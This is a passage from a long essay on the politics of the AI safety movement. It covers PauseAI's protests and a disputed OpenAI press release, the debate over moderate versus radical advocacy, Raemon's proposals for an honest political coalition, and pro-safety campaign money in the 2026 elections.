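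A commenter named Rudolf argued for the strict standards. He thought it unclear whether environmentalism had done more good than harm. Its basic science is straightforward and it has won large victories, but environmentalists have also spent enormous effort opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which he blamed on bad reasoning. He thought protest works best against plain political oppression, while complicated technical problems need slower and more detailed persuasion. He added that a movement's methods determine whom it attracts, and those people then choose its later methods.

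Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. He replied that doing nothing was riskier and gave counterexamples, such as the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. Trading examples settles little, since each of them picked movements that suited his case. Rudolf contrasted his examples with effective altruism, which he thought had quite likely done good overall, a risky choice eighteen months after FTX collapsed. His point about recruits, which describes how a movement's aims can change without anyone deciding to change them, is stronger because it doesn't depend on the examples.

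Miller also replied that PauseAI has its policy in its name, so its aim is harder to distort than something like "environmental justice". The same thread gives some reason to doubt this. Miller said he would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. He guessed that GPT-5 carried roughly that risk, so he would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then pause. The commenter who wanted reasonable protests would support a pause only if the chance of doom were above about one in three, and preferred it to come later. Elmore wanted the pause immediately. All three could have carried the same sign, and a passer-by would not have known that they disagreed about whether to stop the next model.

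Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had used the environmentalist comparison in 2023 to describe two possible futures for the AI safety community. In one, its members know more about cutting-edge models than anyone else, talented young researchers come to them to discuss their work, and governments have competent people to turn to when the public demands regulation. In the other, the community reaches far more people but drives away the experts. Its members exaggerate the dangers of existing models, feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT, and block useful safety research because it might also speed up AI. The laws they win are full of loopholes. Ngo said that he was caricaturing, and that he was asking advocates to consider these drawbacks rather than to stop.

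One reply argued that the reverse could happen: the experts might make steady progress that comes too late, while the mass movement wins national legislation and international cooperation, as environmentalists did with clean energy. Ngo conceded that activists had helped to get money into renewables, but he thought money would do less for alignment research, where progress is harder to measure. In 2026 he reported in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that a research organisation called Resolution had offered him a job and then withdrawn it, because his public political opinions might make other researchers harder to hire. Those opinions went well beyond pausing AI, so the episode is better evidence that politics in general puts experts off than that PauseAI does.

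### The charter and the usage policy

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the rules for customers. News followed that it was working with the Pentagon. Elmore was already planning a general protest at OpenAI for 12 February, and she made ending that relationship its immediate demand. In the press release she mistakenly wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out the company's mission. She had quoted the charter in an early draft and begun using the word "charter" for both documents. She later said that this wording had led her to half believe that OpenAI had broken a much more serious promise.

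When she noticed, she replaced the word, added a note about the earlier version, told the protesters' group chat and spent hours tracking down people who might have repeated the claim. She also decided to have her first employee check everything PauseAI US put out. Hardly anyone criticized this part of the correction.

Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, accepted that the charter mistake was honest but thought the corrected version still misled people. OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still banned using its services to develop weapons, and the old policy would never have stopped it from signing a separate military contract. The day after the protest, three participants told Samin they were surprised to learn what the work was. Three or four pro-Palestinian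 activists had come because of the Pentagon message. Samin, who had also attended, suggested that a good test of a protest is whether people become more likely to support it as they learn more about its subject.

Jason, a commenter, agreed that an ordinary reader would assume the work was military in the usual sense, and said that reader would probably stop listening to the organisation after learning it wasn't. He declined to call the text deceptive, because that implies intent. Habryka had stayed away from the protest partly because of the messaging. He objected that Elmore still treated the usage policy as a promise by OpenAI, when such rules bind the customers. He didn't think it was especially egregious, and he sympathised with someone trying to rethink a protest while running it. Another commenter called the affair a storm in a teacup.

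Elmore told Samin's readers that she and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to guess how a newcomer would read the text. She said she would have cut the suggestion of hypocrisy if she had been thinking clearly, but she still considered the Pentagon work a fair target because cybersecurity could lead to weapons. Samin wanted the community to set up a way to catch misleading messages. Elmore answered that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and would not submit to such a system.

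She also said that space was limited and that rationalists underrate the downside of extra words. That is true of placards, but this announcement ran to three paragraphs, one of them partly about people who find meaning in their jobs, so it had room for the words "on cybersecurity". The episode better fits the complaint about uninformed audiences, because the protesters who came in response to the announcement didn't know enough to correct it, and the people who objected were well-informed members of the community. Elmore blamed haste, and said she would gladly have sent out a better correction if somebody had given her one. Her explanation is believable but not very reassuring, since campaigns are usually in a hurry.

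### Who corrects the moderates?

Buck Shlegeris (2025) generalized the point about audiences in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, looks for cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt and spends much of his time trying to persuade their staff. He calls people like himself moderates, and those who seek costly restrictions, such as PauseAI and MIRI, radicals. He argues that if he bluffs about AI, his listeners notice and think less of him. They can challenge a particular step in his argument, and they often teach him something. He can add caveats without losing them and see whether they do what he asked.

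He argued that radicals mostly address people who know little and whose attention they first have to get. Many of the radicals he knows seem to him sloppy and out of touch, and repeat slogans like the soldiers in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. He granted that moderates can grow too friendly with AI companies, that working inside one is even riskier, and that none of this shows that the moderates' strategy is right. He also accused activists of neglecting the problem. PauseAI UK's main organiser replied that he himself had thought about it a lot.

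Yudkowsky answered that moderates are selected for holding agreeable beliefs. His examples came from people around Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work. One was a report that used comparisons with the human brain to estimate when AGI would arrive, with a median around 2050. The other was Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe, which Yudkowsky said assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts as an agent. He thought these numbers became popular because they sounded reasonable at social gatherings.

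Yudkowsky had got some facts wrong. A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong *incentives* to build a much more narrowly defined kind of system, one that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works. Shlegeris added that the brain report dated from 2020, not 2021. Yudkowsky accepted both corrections and said he had been posting from his phone. Another commenter noted that the report's estimate was about a 25% chance of AGI by 2040, so even if Yudkowsky's own median had been 2040, the gap was modest.

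This only partly answers Shlegeris, who was defending moderate *strategies*, which a person can pursue while holding extreme beliefs. The thread also illustrates Shlegeris's claim rather well. A leading radical made two errors in front of informed readers, and they corrected him, which a television audience could not have done. Yudkowsky's mechanism still matters because an informed audience can share a mistake, and then nobody in it will catch the error.

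Several other commenters expanded on that weakness. One observed that nearly all of Shlegeris's advantages apply even more to being a physicist, and compared his argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, moderates get good feedback partly because they ask easier questions, such as which cheap measure a company might adopt, while radicals ask how to change how the whole world governs AI. Someone replied that the two groups weren't really asking different questions. The commenter soon withdrew this as about half wrong, but still held that many of the groups' questions overlap, such as how fast AI will improve and why it is dangerous.

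Friendship is also a problem, because the better people know someone, the harder they find it to see that person's work as harmful. One commenter thought this was the main cause of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Someone replied that moderates mostly deal with companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything bad. But company staff also decide which objections count as serious, and a moderate who has to satisfy them will tend to accept the limits they take for granted. Shlegeris listed being able to say controversial things privately as an advantage, but a commenter asked whether it was a disadvantage, since outsiders who disagree never get the chance to answer.

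Each kind of audience fails to correct a different kind of error. The public doesn't correct a campaigner who gets details wrong, and company staff may not challenge a moderate's belief that the companies should keep developing AI. Shlegeris's argument is convincing about details but less helpful on whether to stop AI development, the question the radicals care about most.

### Elmore's break with effective altruism

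The quarrel over the press release hurt Elmore badly, and at the time she accused effective altruists of lacking the courage to oppose AI companies. Late in 2025 she wrote on the EA Forum that she no longer considered herself one of them. She had spent a lot of time answering demanding questions during the forum's 2024 donation election, a vote that allocates money to charities, and PauseAI US had ranked well but won none of the prize money. She now thought members demanded rigour because it felt virtuous and spared them from considering a pause. She said they had refused to come to her protests and then used the low turnout as a reason to dismiss her.

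The complaint about attendance is fair, at least against anyone who did both. Her wider charge is harder to assess, because if asking for evidence counts as evasion, a sincere critic can't show sincerity. It would help to know whether the community also asks for evidence from people who work with the companies. Commenters on Shlegeris's post asked whether his persuasion had achieved anything. He pointed to companies that were researching and planning to use AI control, a set of methods for getting safe work out of models that nobody fully trusts. Somebody immediately asked whether the companies would have done so anyway. This is only one thread, and it doesn't show how funders behave.

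Some people who answered Elmore wanted figures on what PauseAI had achieved and what it had cost. Others thought the disagreement depended on a few uncertain quantities, such as how the public would respond to a pause campaign and how much safety work was possible inside the companies. Jason doubted that effective altruists were united against her, since many of her posts had been popular on the forum. She accused another critic of threatening not to care about AI risk, and a third person pointed out that the critic had made personal sacrifices to work on it and had helped one of her staff with a project on lobbying Congress. Her defenders said that her anger attracted people tired of the forum's manners and that polite debate had become a substitute for action.

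One commenter told Elmore that she did not seem open to being convinced, and she agreed. She said that she already knew the arguments, and that effective altruists would change their minds when a pause became popular, not when she out-argued them. She may be right about what changes minds. But after the protest at OpenAI, people like these noticed what her proofreaders had missed, and a campaigner who stops listening to them has to find that kind of criticism elsewhere.

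PauseAI US then had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, and Elmore hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. In April 2026 the movement faced a more serious worry about who hears its message, after an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) covered the questions that both groups then faced. Stop AI is separate from PauseAI, and Elmore says she expelled its founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. According to Stop AI, the man accused of the attack had joined its public forum months earlier, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he got a firm yes. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, told Fortune that nonviolent organising matters all the more because it gives people "something other than violence to do". One case can't show whether she is right, or whether warnings of extinction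 make violence more likely.

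## Allies, loyalty and campaign money

Campaigns need donors, co-signers and friendly politicians, and campaigners are reluctant to criticise each new ally. In a December 2025 post, *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, Raemon, who helps to run LessWrong, described how this could harm people's judgement. He wanted a powerful political bloc that would stop anyone from building dangerous AI, but he thought the naive ways of creating one would destroy what was good about the rationalist community.

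### How allies protect one another

Raemon calls the problem "mutual reputation alliances", in which people in politics tacitly agree to recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. To learn whether a candidate keeps promises, and would still keep them after gaining power, a donor has to ask people who have worked with the candidate. Those people are often allies, and if they know something damaging, they will share it only when nobody can trace it to them. Some stay silent out of fear, since a powerful person can retaliate or threaten to sue for libel. A donor who hears the secret has to protect the source, which is a reason for the donor to avoid the subject too.

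A donor can learn much less from the silence of allies than from the silence of people who decide independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that a candidate is untrustworthy, and asks five former colleagues who know the truth. Each would warn the donor about an untrustworthy candidate half the time, and none would warn about a trustworthy one. If the five decide independently and none gives a warning, the chance that the candidate is untrustworthy falls to about 0.8%. If they are allies who either all speak or all keep quiet, the donor learns no more from five silences than from one, and the chance is still 11%.

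Money adds another difficulty, because outsiders learn what to say to get it. Before FTX collapsed, Raemon heard people say outright that anyone could get free money by claiming to care about the right causes. He calls "I believe in AI safety" an easy password to fake. A commenter in another LessWrong thread remembered people starting projects on dubious premises to appeal to FTX, and thought much the same was still happening around Open Philanthropy. The commenter also accused people in AI safety of routinely planning how to shape others' beliefs. Someone with ten years in the community had never seen this and considered FTX an extreme case.

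### The Flynn and Bores donations

In 2022 Raemon gave money to Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress, and felt "kinda skeezy about it". The only argument he had heard for donating was that Flynn was an effective altruist, so it would be good to have him in office. Raemon more or less agreed, but he would not have defended the donation in public.

In 2025 Raemon gave $7,000 to Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, and felt fairly confident about the donation. He didn't trust Bores's advocates to have noticed if their candidate were a sociopath, but Bores had got the RAISE Act through the state legislature. The act requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state, and Raemon thought it looked reasonable. Someone else had also argued that early money would help Bores win. Anyone could check the act without knowing Bores or his friends,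 whereas the case for Flynn depended on trusting the community he came from.

Eric Neyman, who argued for Bores on LessWrong, was open about his reasoning. He estimated that donations on the first day would do about 20% more good than later ones, and told readers who might want a government job to first consider the effect on their careers. When he recommended Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, he added that people in federal policy might prefer to wait, because Nancy Pelosi still held the seat and backing a challenger could hurt them. The advice was considerate, but it also shows that the people who know most about politicians can have the most to lose by publicly supporting or opposing them.

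Bores became the top target of Leading the Future, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and its backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bores warned that the super PAC's spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) that groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent more than $10 million to help him.

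Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the final spending at $19 million by pro-safety groups for Bores and $8 million by Leading the Future against him. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former New York City mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either, and pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

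Lasher's pledge shows that Raemon's reasoning was incomplete. A candidate's record helps predict what he would do in office, but the value of a donation also depends on what his opponent would do. A commenter under Raemon's post had made the same point, adding that the comparison is very hard. Bores had already written an AI law, so he might still have achieved more than Lasher will, but the difference between them was probably smaller than the difference between Bores and an opponent of regulation.

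### Watchdogs and the people who watch them

Raemon proposed that some people should rally donors while others evaluate the candidates. Few people are good at both, and rallying often requires a more partisan mindset. Because early fundraising tends to be kept quiet so that rivals can't respond, the evaluators would circulate their findings privately at first and publish them later for anyone to check. They would give the highest ratings to candidates who had stood by a principle when it hurt them politically or had passed a useful bill, and much less credit for private assurances. They would also watch the bloc itself for gradual corruption.

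He wanted these watchdogs to work as individuals, because people in an organisation hesitate to say things that might damage their colleagues' reputations. As he understood it, this had been a problem at Open Philanthropy. He also suggested public prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a candidate will keep a specific promise. An evaluator who repeatedly predicted broken promises would build a track record, which would give donors some reason to trust that person's judgements about private information.

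Raemon told commenters who treated all this as fantasy that the networks already existed. Over the previous year, organisers had circulated documents, messaged thousands of people and persuaded hundreds to donate. He wanted to add checks to networks that were already raising a lot of money.

One commenter asked who would check the evaluators, and argued that at some point people have to share values and trust one another. Raemon answered that readers would spot-check the published reports, and that the system only had to be good enough to justify larger donations. Another commenter thought that much of the work could happen in public, as it does at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Raemon had the impression that PolitiFact had started out reasonably neutral and become a partisan mouthpiece, and he worried that a similar organisation would end up telling its audience what they wanted to hear.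 He preferred individual evaluators, but they have audiences too, so choosing them doesn't remove that danger.

The commenters also disagreed about whether breaking promises hurts politicians. A former member of Britain's Liberal Democrats recalled that the party had pledged in 2010 not to raise university tuition fees, then joined a government that tripled them, and fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election. The commenter conceded that voters may have been angry about austerity instead. Libel was a more practical problem, since a market on whether someone will betray their principles could lead to a lawsuit, and a rich political bloc has enough money to be worth suing. One suggestion was that a separate organisation pay for the evaluators' legal defence.

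The most serious objection was that honest people can want incompatible things. The commenter who raised it cited the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. In the commenter's account, a donor gave the club $200 million and issued an ultimatum about immigration, the members split, and the winning side turned a bipartisan club into a left-wing one. Better information about candidates' characters would not have prevented that, because the donor was open about what he wanted and the club needed his money.

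### Borrowed causes

Campaigners can also find allies by taking up a concern that isn't their main one. Before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers on extinction, it campaigned against deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. In 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who had worked on that campaign, published an essay attacking AI policy groups for avoiding the subject of extinction. Habryka responded that the deepfakes campaign had itself been misleading. He said it greatly exaggerated the problem, cherry-picked statistics and relied on mood instead of argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because he doubted its staff were very worried about deepfakes and thought they mostly wanted to slow down AI.

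Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. On its web page, the campaign explained that deepfakes help people commit fraud and make sexual images of others without their consent, and that a single photograph or ten seconds of someone's voice is enough to make one. He said the page was for the public and an accompanying report gave the full argument. He asked Habryka which passages exaggerated the problem. Habryka had also said that regulating AI heavily because of deepfakes would fail a cost-benefit test if there were no risk of extinction, and Alfour complained that nobody had sent him an argument for this.

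Alfour is right that the harms of deepfakes are real, and Habryka did not identify a false statistic in this exchange. But Alfour's own definition of lying includes misleading people about one's beliefs, so ControlAI's reasons for choosing deepfakes matter. His essay said that ControlAI had started with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to begin raising funds, and that it had talked about extinction along with many other things. Someone who joined to stop fake pornography might well have been surprised to learn about the funding. Another commenter told Alfour that his critics were his allies and were trying to help him see more clearly, which is nearly the opposite of what Raemon means by an alliance.

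Joseph Miller's position on artists avoids most of this trouble. He thinks PauseAI can honestly work with artists, who have their own quarrel with AI companies, as long as it states its motive. An illustrator who marches with PauseAI and knows the group fears human extinction has no reason to feel deceived. But PauseAI's members could still start to overlook a bad argument about copyright because the people who make it reliably turn up to protests.

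### Should LessWrong take sides?

In 2025, LessWrong gave its homepage a dark theme and a large banner advertising preorders of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neyman thought it was good for people to buy the book, but he valued LessWrong as a neutral place for discussing ideas rigorously, and to him the banner looked like an endorsement. A second critic said that earlier banners had advertised events, fundraisers and the site's own writing, while this one advertised a commercial product with a strong thesis and seemed to make belief in a high chance of doom as central to LessWrong as truth-seeking.

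Habryka, who had read a preview copy, replied that the site promotes opinionated posts all the time and that the book was very good. Members of the team said they would also promote an equally good book by someone they disagreed with, such as the economist Robin Hanson. Habryka's main concern was that readers could not get the book yet and had only its reputation to judge it by.

His colleagues were frank about their motives. One thought the promotion was 80% to 95% what the site normally does for good writing, but said that agreement with the book might have led to some extra effort. The same person said that much of the motivation was to promote Yudkowsky, who founded the site. Someone who had worked on the banner said that it used up some of LessWrong's reputation as a site without advertisements, but that the subject was important enough to justify this. That is how an advocate reasons,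 and it is better evidence for Neyman's worry than the banner itself. But the team volunteered all this in public, to its critics, which members of a mutual reputation alliance would avoid doing.

Someone also posted a "Statement of Support" for the book on LessWrong that year, and Raemon was wary of it. He thought users should feel free to argue that a project will do good or harm, and to discuss which opinions the community accepts, but should not use posts to change which opinions are acceptable. After a commenter objected that people must be able to propose new norms, he agreed that he had put this too strongly. He mainly objected to posts that shame people by making anyone who disagrees feel like a bad person. He thought campaigners might need a different forum for rallying support. He didn't discuss one advantage of a public show of support, which is that it corrects the false impression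 that few people are worried, an impression people get when everyone who is worried keeps quiet.

### The case for a broader coalition

Some campaigners think the movement has too few allies and worries too much about the ones it might gain. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026 after the attack on Sam Altman's house, made this case. It suggested that the attack, and the cheers it drew from many people online, may have been a foreseeable result of raising an alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. A protest outside Anthropic that March had drawn at most a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI.

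Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that large protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these problems stem from investors and executives who answer to nobody, which is also what worries people in AI safety. John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now and worries mainly about extinction, said campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

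The policy commentator Anton Leicht disagreed. He feared that a movement that took up every grievance about AI would end up dropping its concern about extinction, and that a badly run one would waste the movement's two main assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A reader also warned that an alliance with the left would turn AI safety into a partisan issue and lose the Republican support it needed.

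The link between insularity and the attack is speculative, since it rests on one man. McCoy's argument about numbers is stronger, because a campaign about extinction risk that few people join has little power over a legislature. But Sherman's own career shows the harm a less cautious ally can do. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The Center dropped him quickly, but his remarks were public, and Raemon was worried about faults that only a candidate's friends can see.

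### Pro-safety money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections tested these alliances on a much larger scale. The biggest pro-safety organisation was Public First Action, a non-profit with linked PACs that supported both Democrats and Republicans. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $44.4 million in spending by pro-safety and populist super PACs, against $27.9 million by pro-industry ones. The populist groups included Guardrails Alliance, which drew support from teachers' unions and AI workers and mainly attacked candidates it considered friendly to the industry.

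Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that the safety PACs had "won big". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future did badly, losing all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. But Gage found that Public First's own record was mixed. Four of its Democrats won, including Wiener, and four of its Republicans lost. A fifth Republican, Pete Ricketts, won in Nebraska. Guessing that the Democrats would win and the Republicans would lose would have been right for eight of those nine candidates.

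The populists' record looked even better, since all ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost. But most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warned that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This supports McCoy's view of what mobilises people, but also Leicht's fear, because voting against a local data centre does not mean supporting a treaty on superintelligence. Hashim thought that AI had decided few votes outside such local contests.

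White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, criticized more broadly how political groups describe their results. She argued that crypto and AI super PACs had gone undefeated only in races they were always going to win, and that most of their money in competitive races had backed losers. A list of winning candidates is another case of filtered evidence, and a donor who sees only the list can't tell whether the money changed anything.

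The advertising in Bores's primary also did little to explain AI risk. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a debate were about him. An industry-backed group called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. One of the commercials supporting him used a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by "Trump's megadonors".

Public First does not have to name its donors, as Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* explained, but Anthropic announced its first gift, of $20 million. By November, Anthropic had given $40 million, according to Gage's figures. The company builds the kind of systems that MIRI and PauseAI want to halt, and it also pays for much of the political work on making them safe. If Public First concluded that Anthropic's models were too dangerous to release, it would have to choose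 between saying so and keeping one of its largest known donors.
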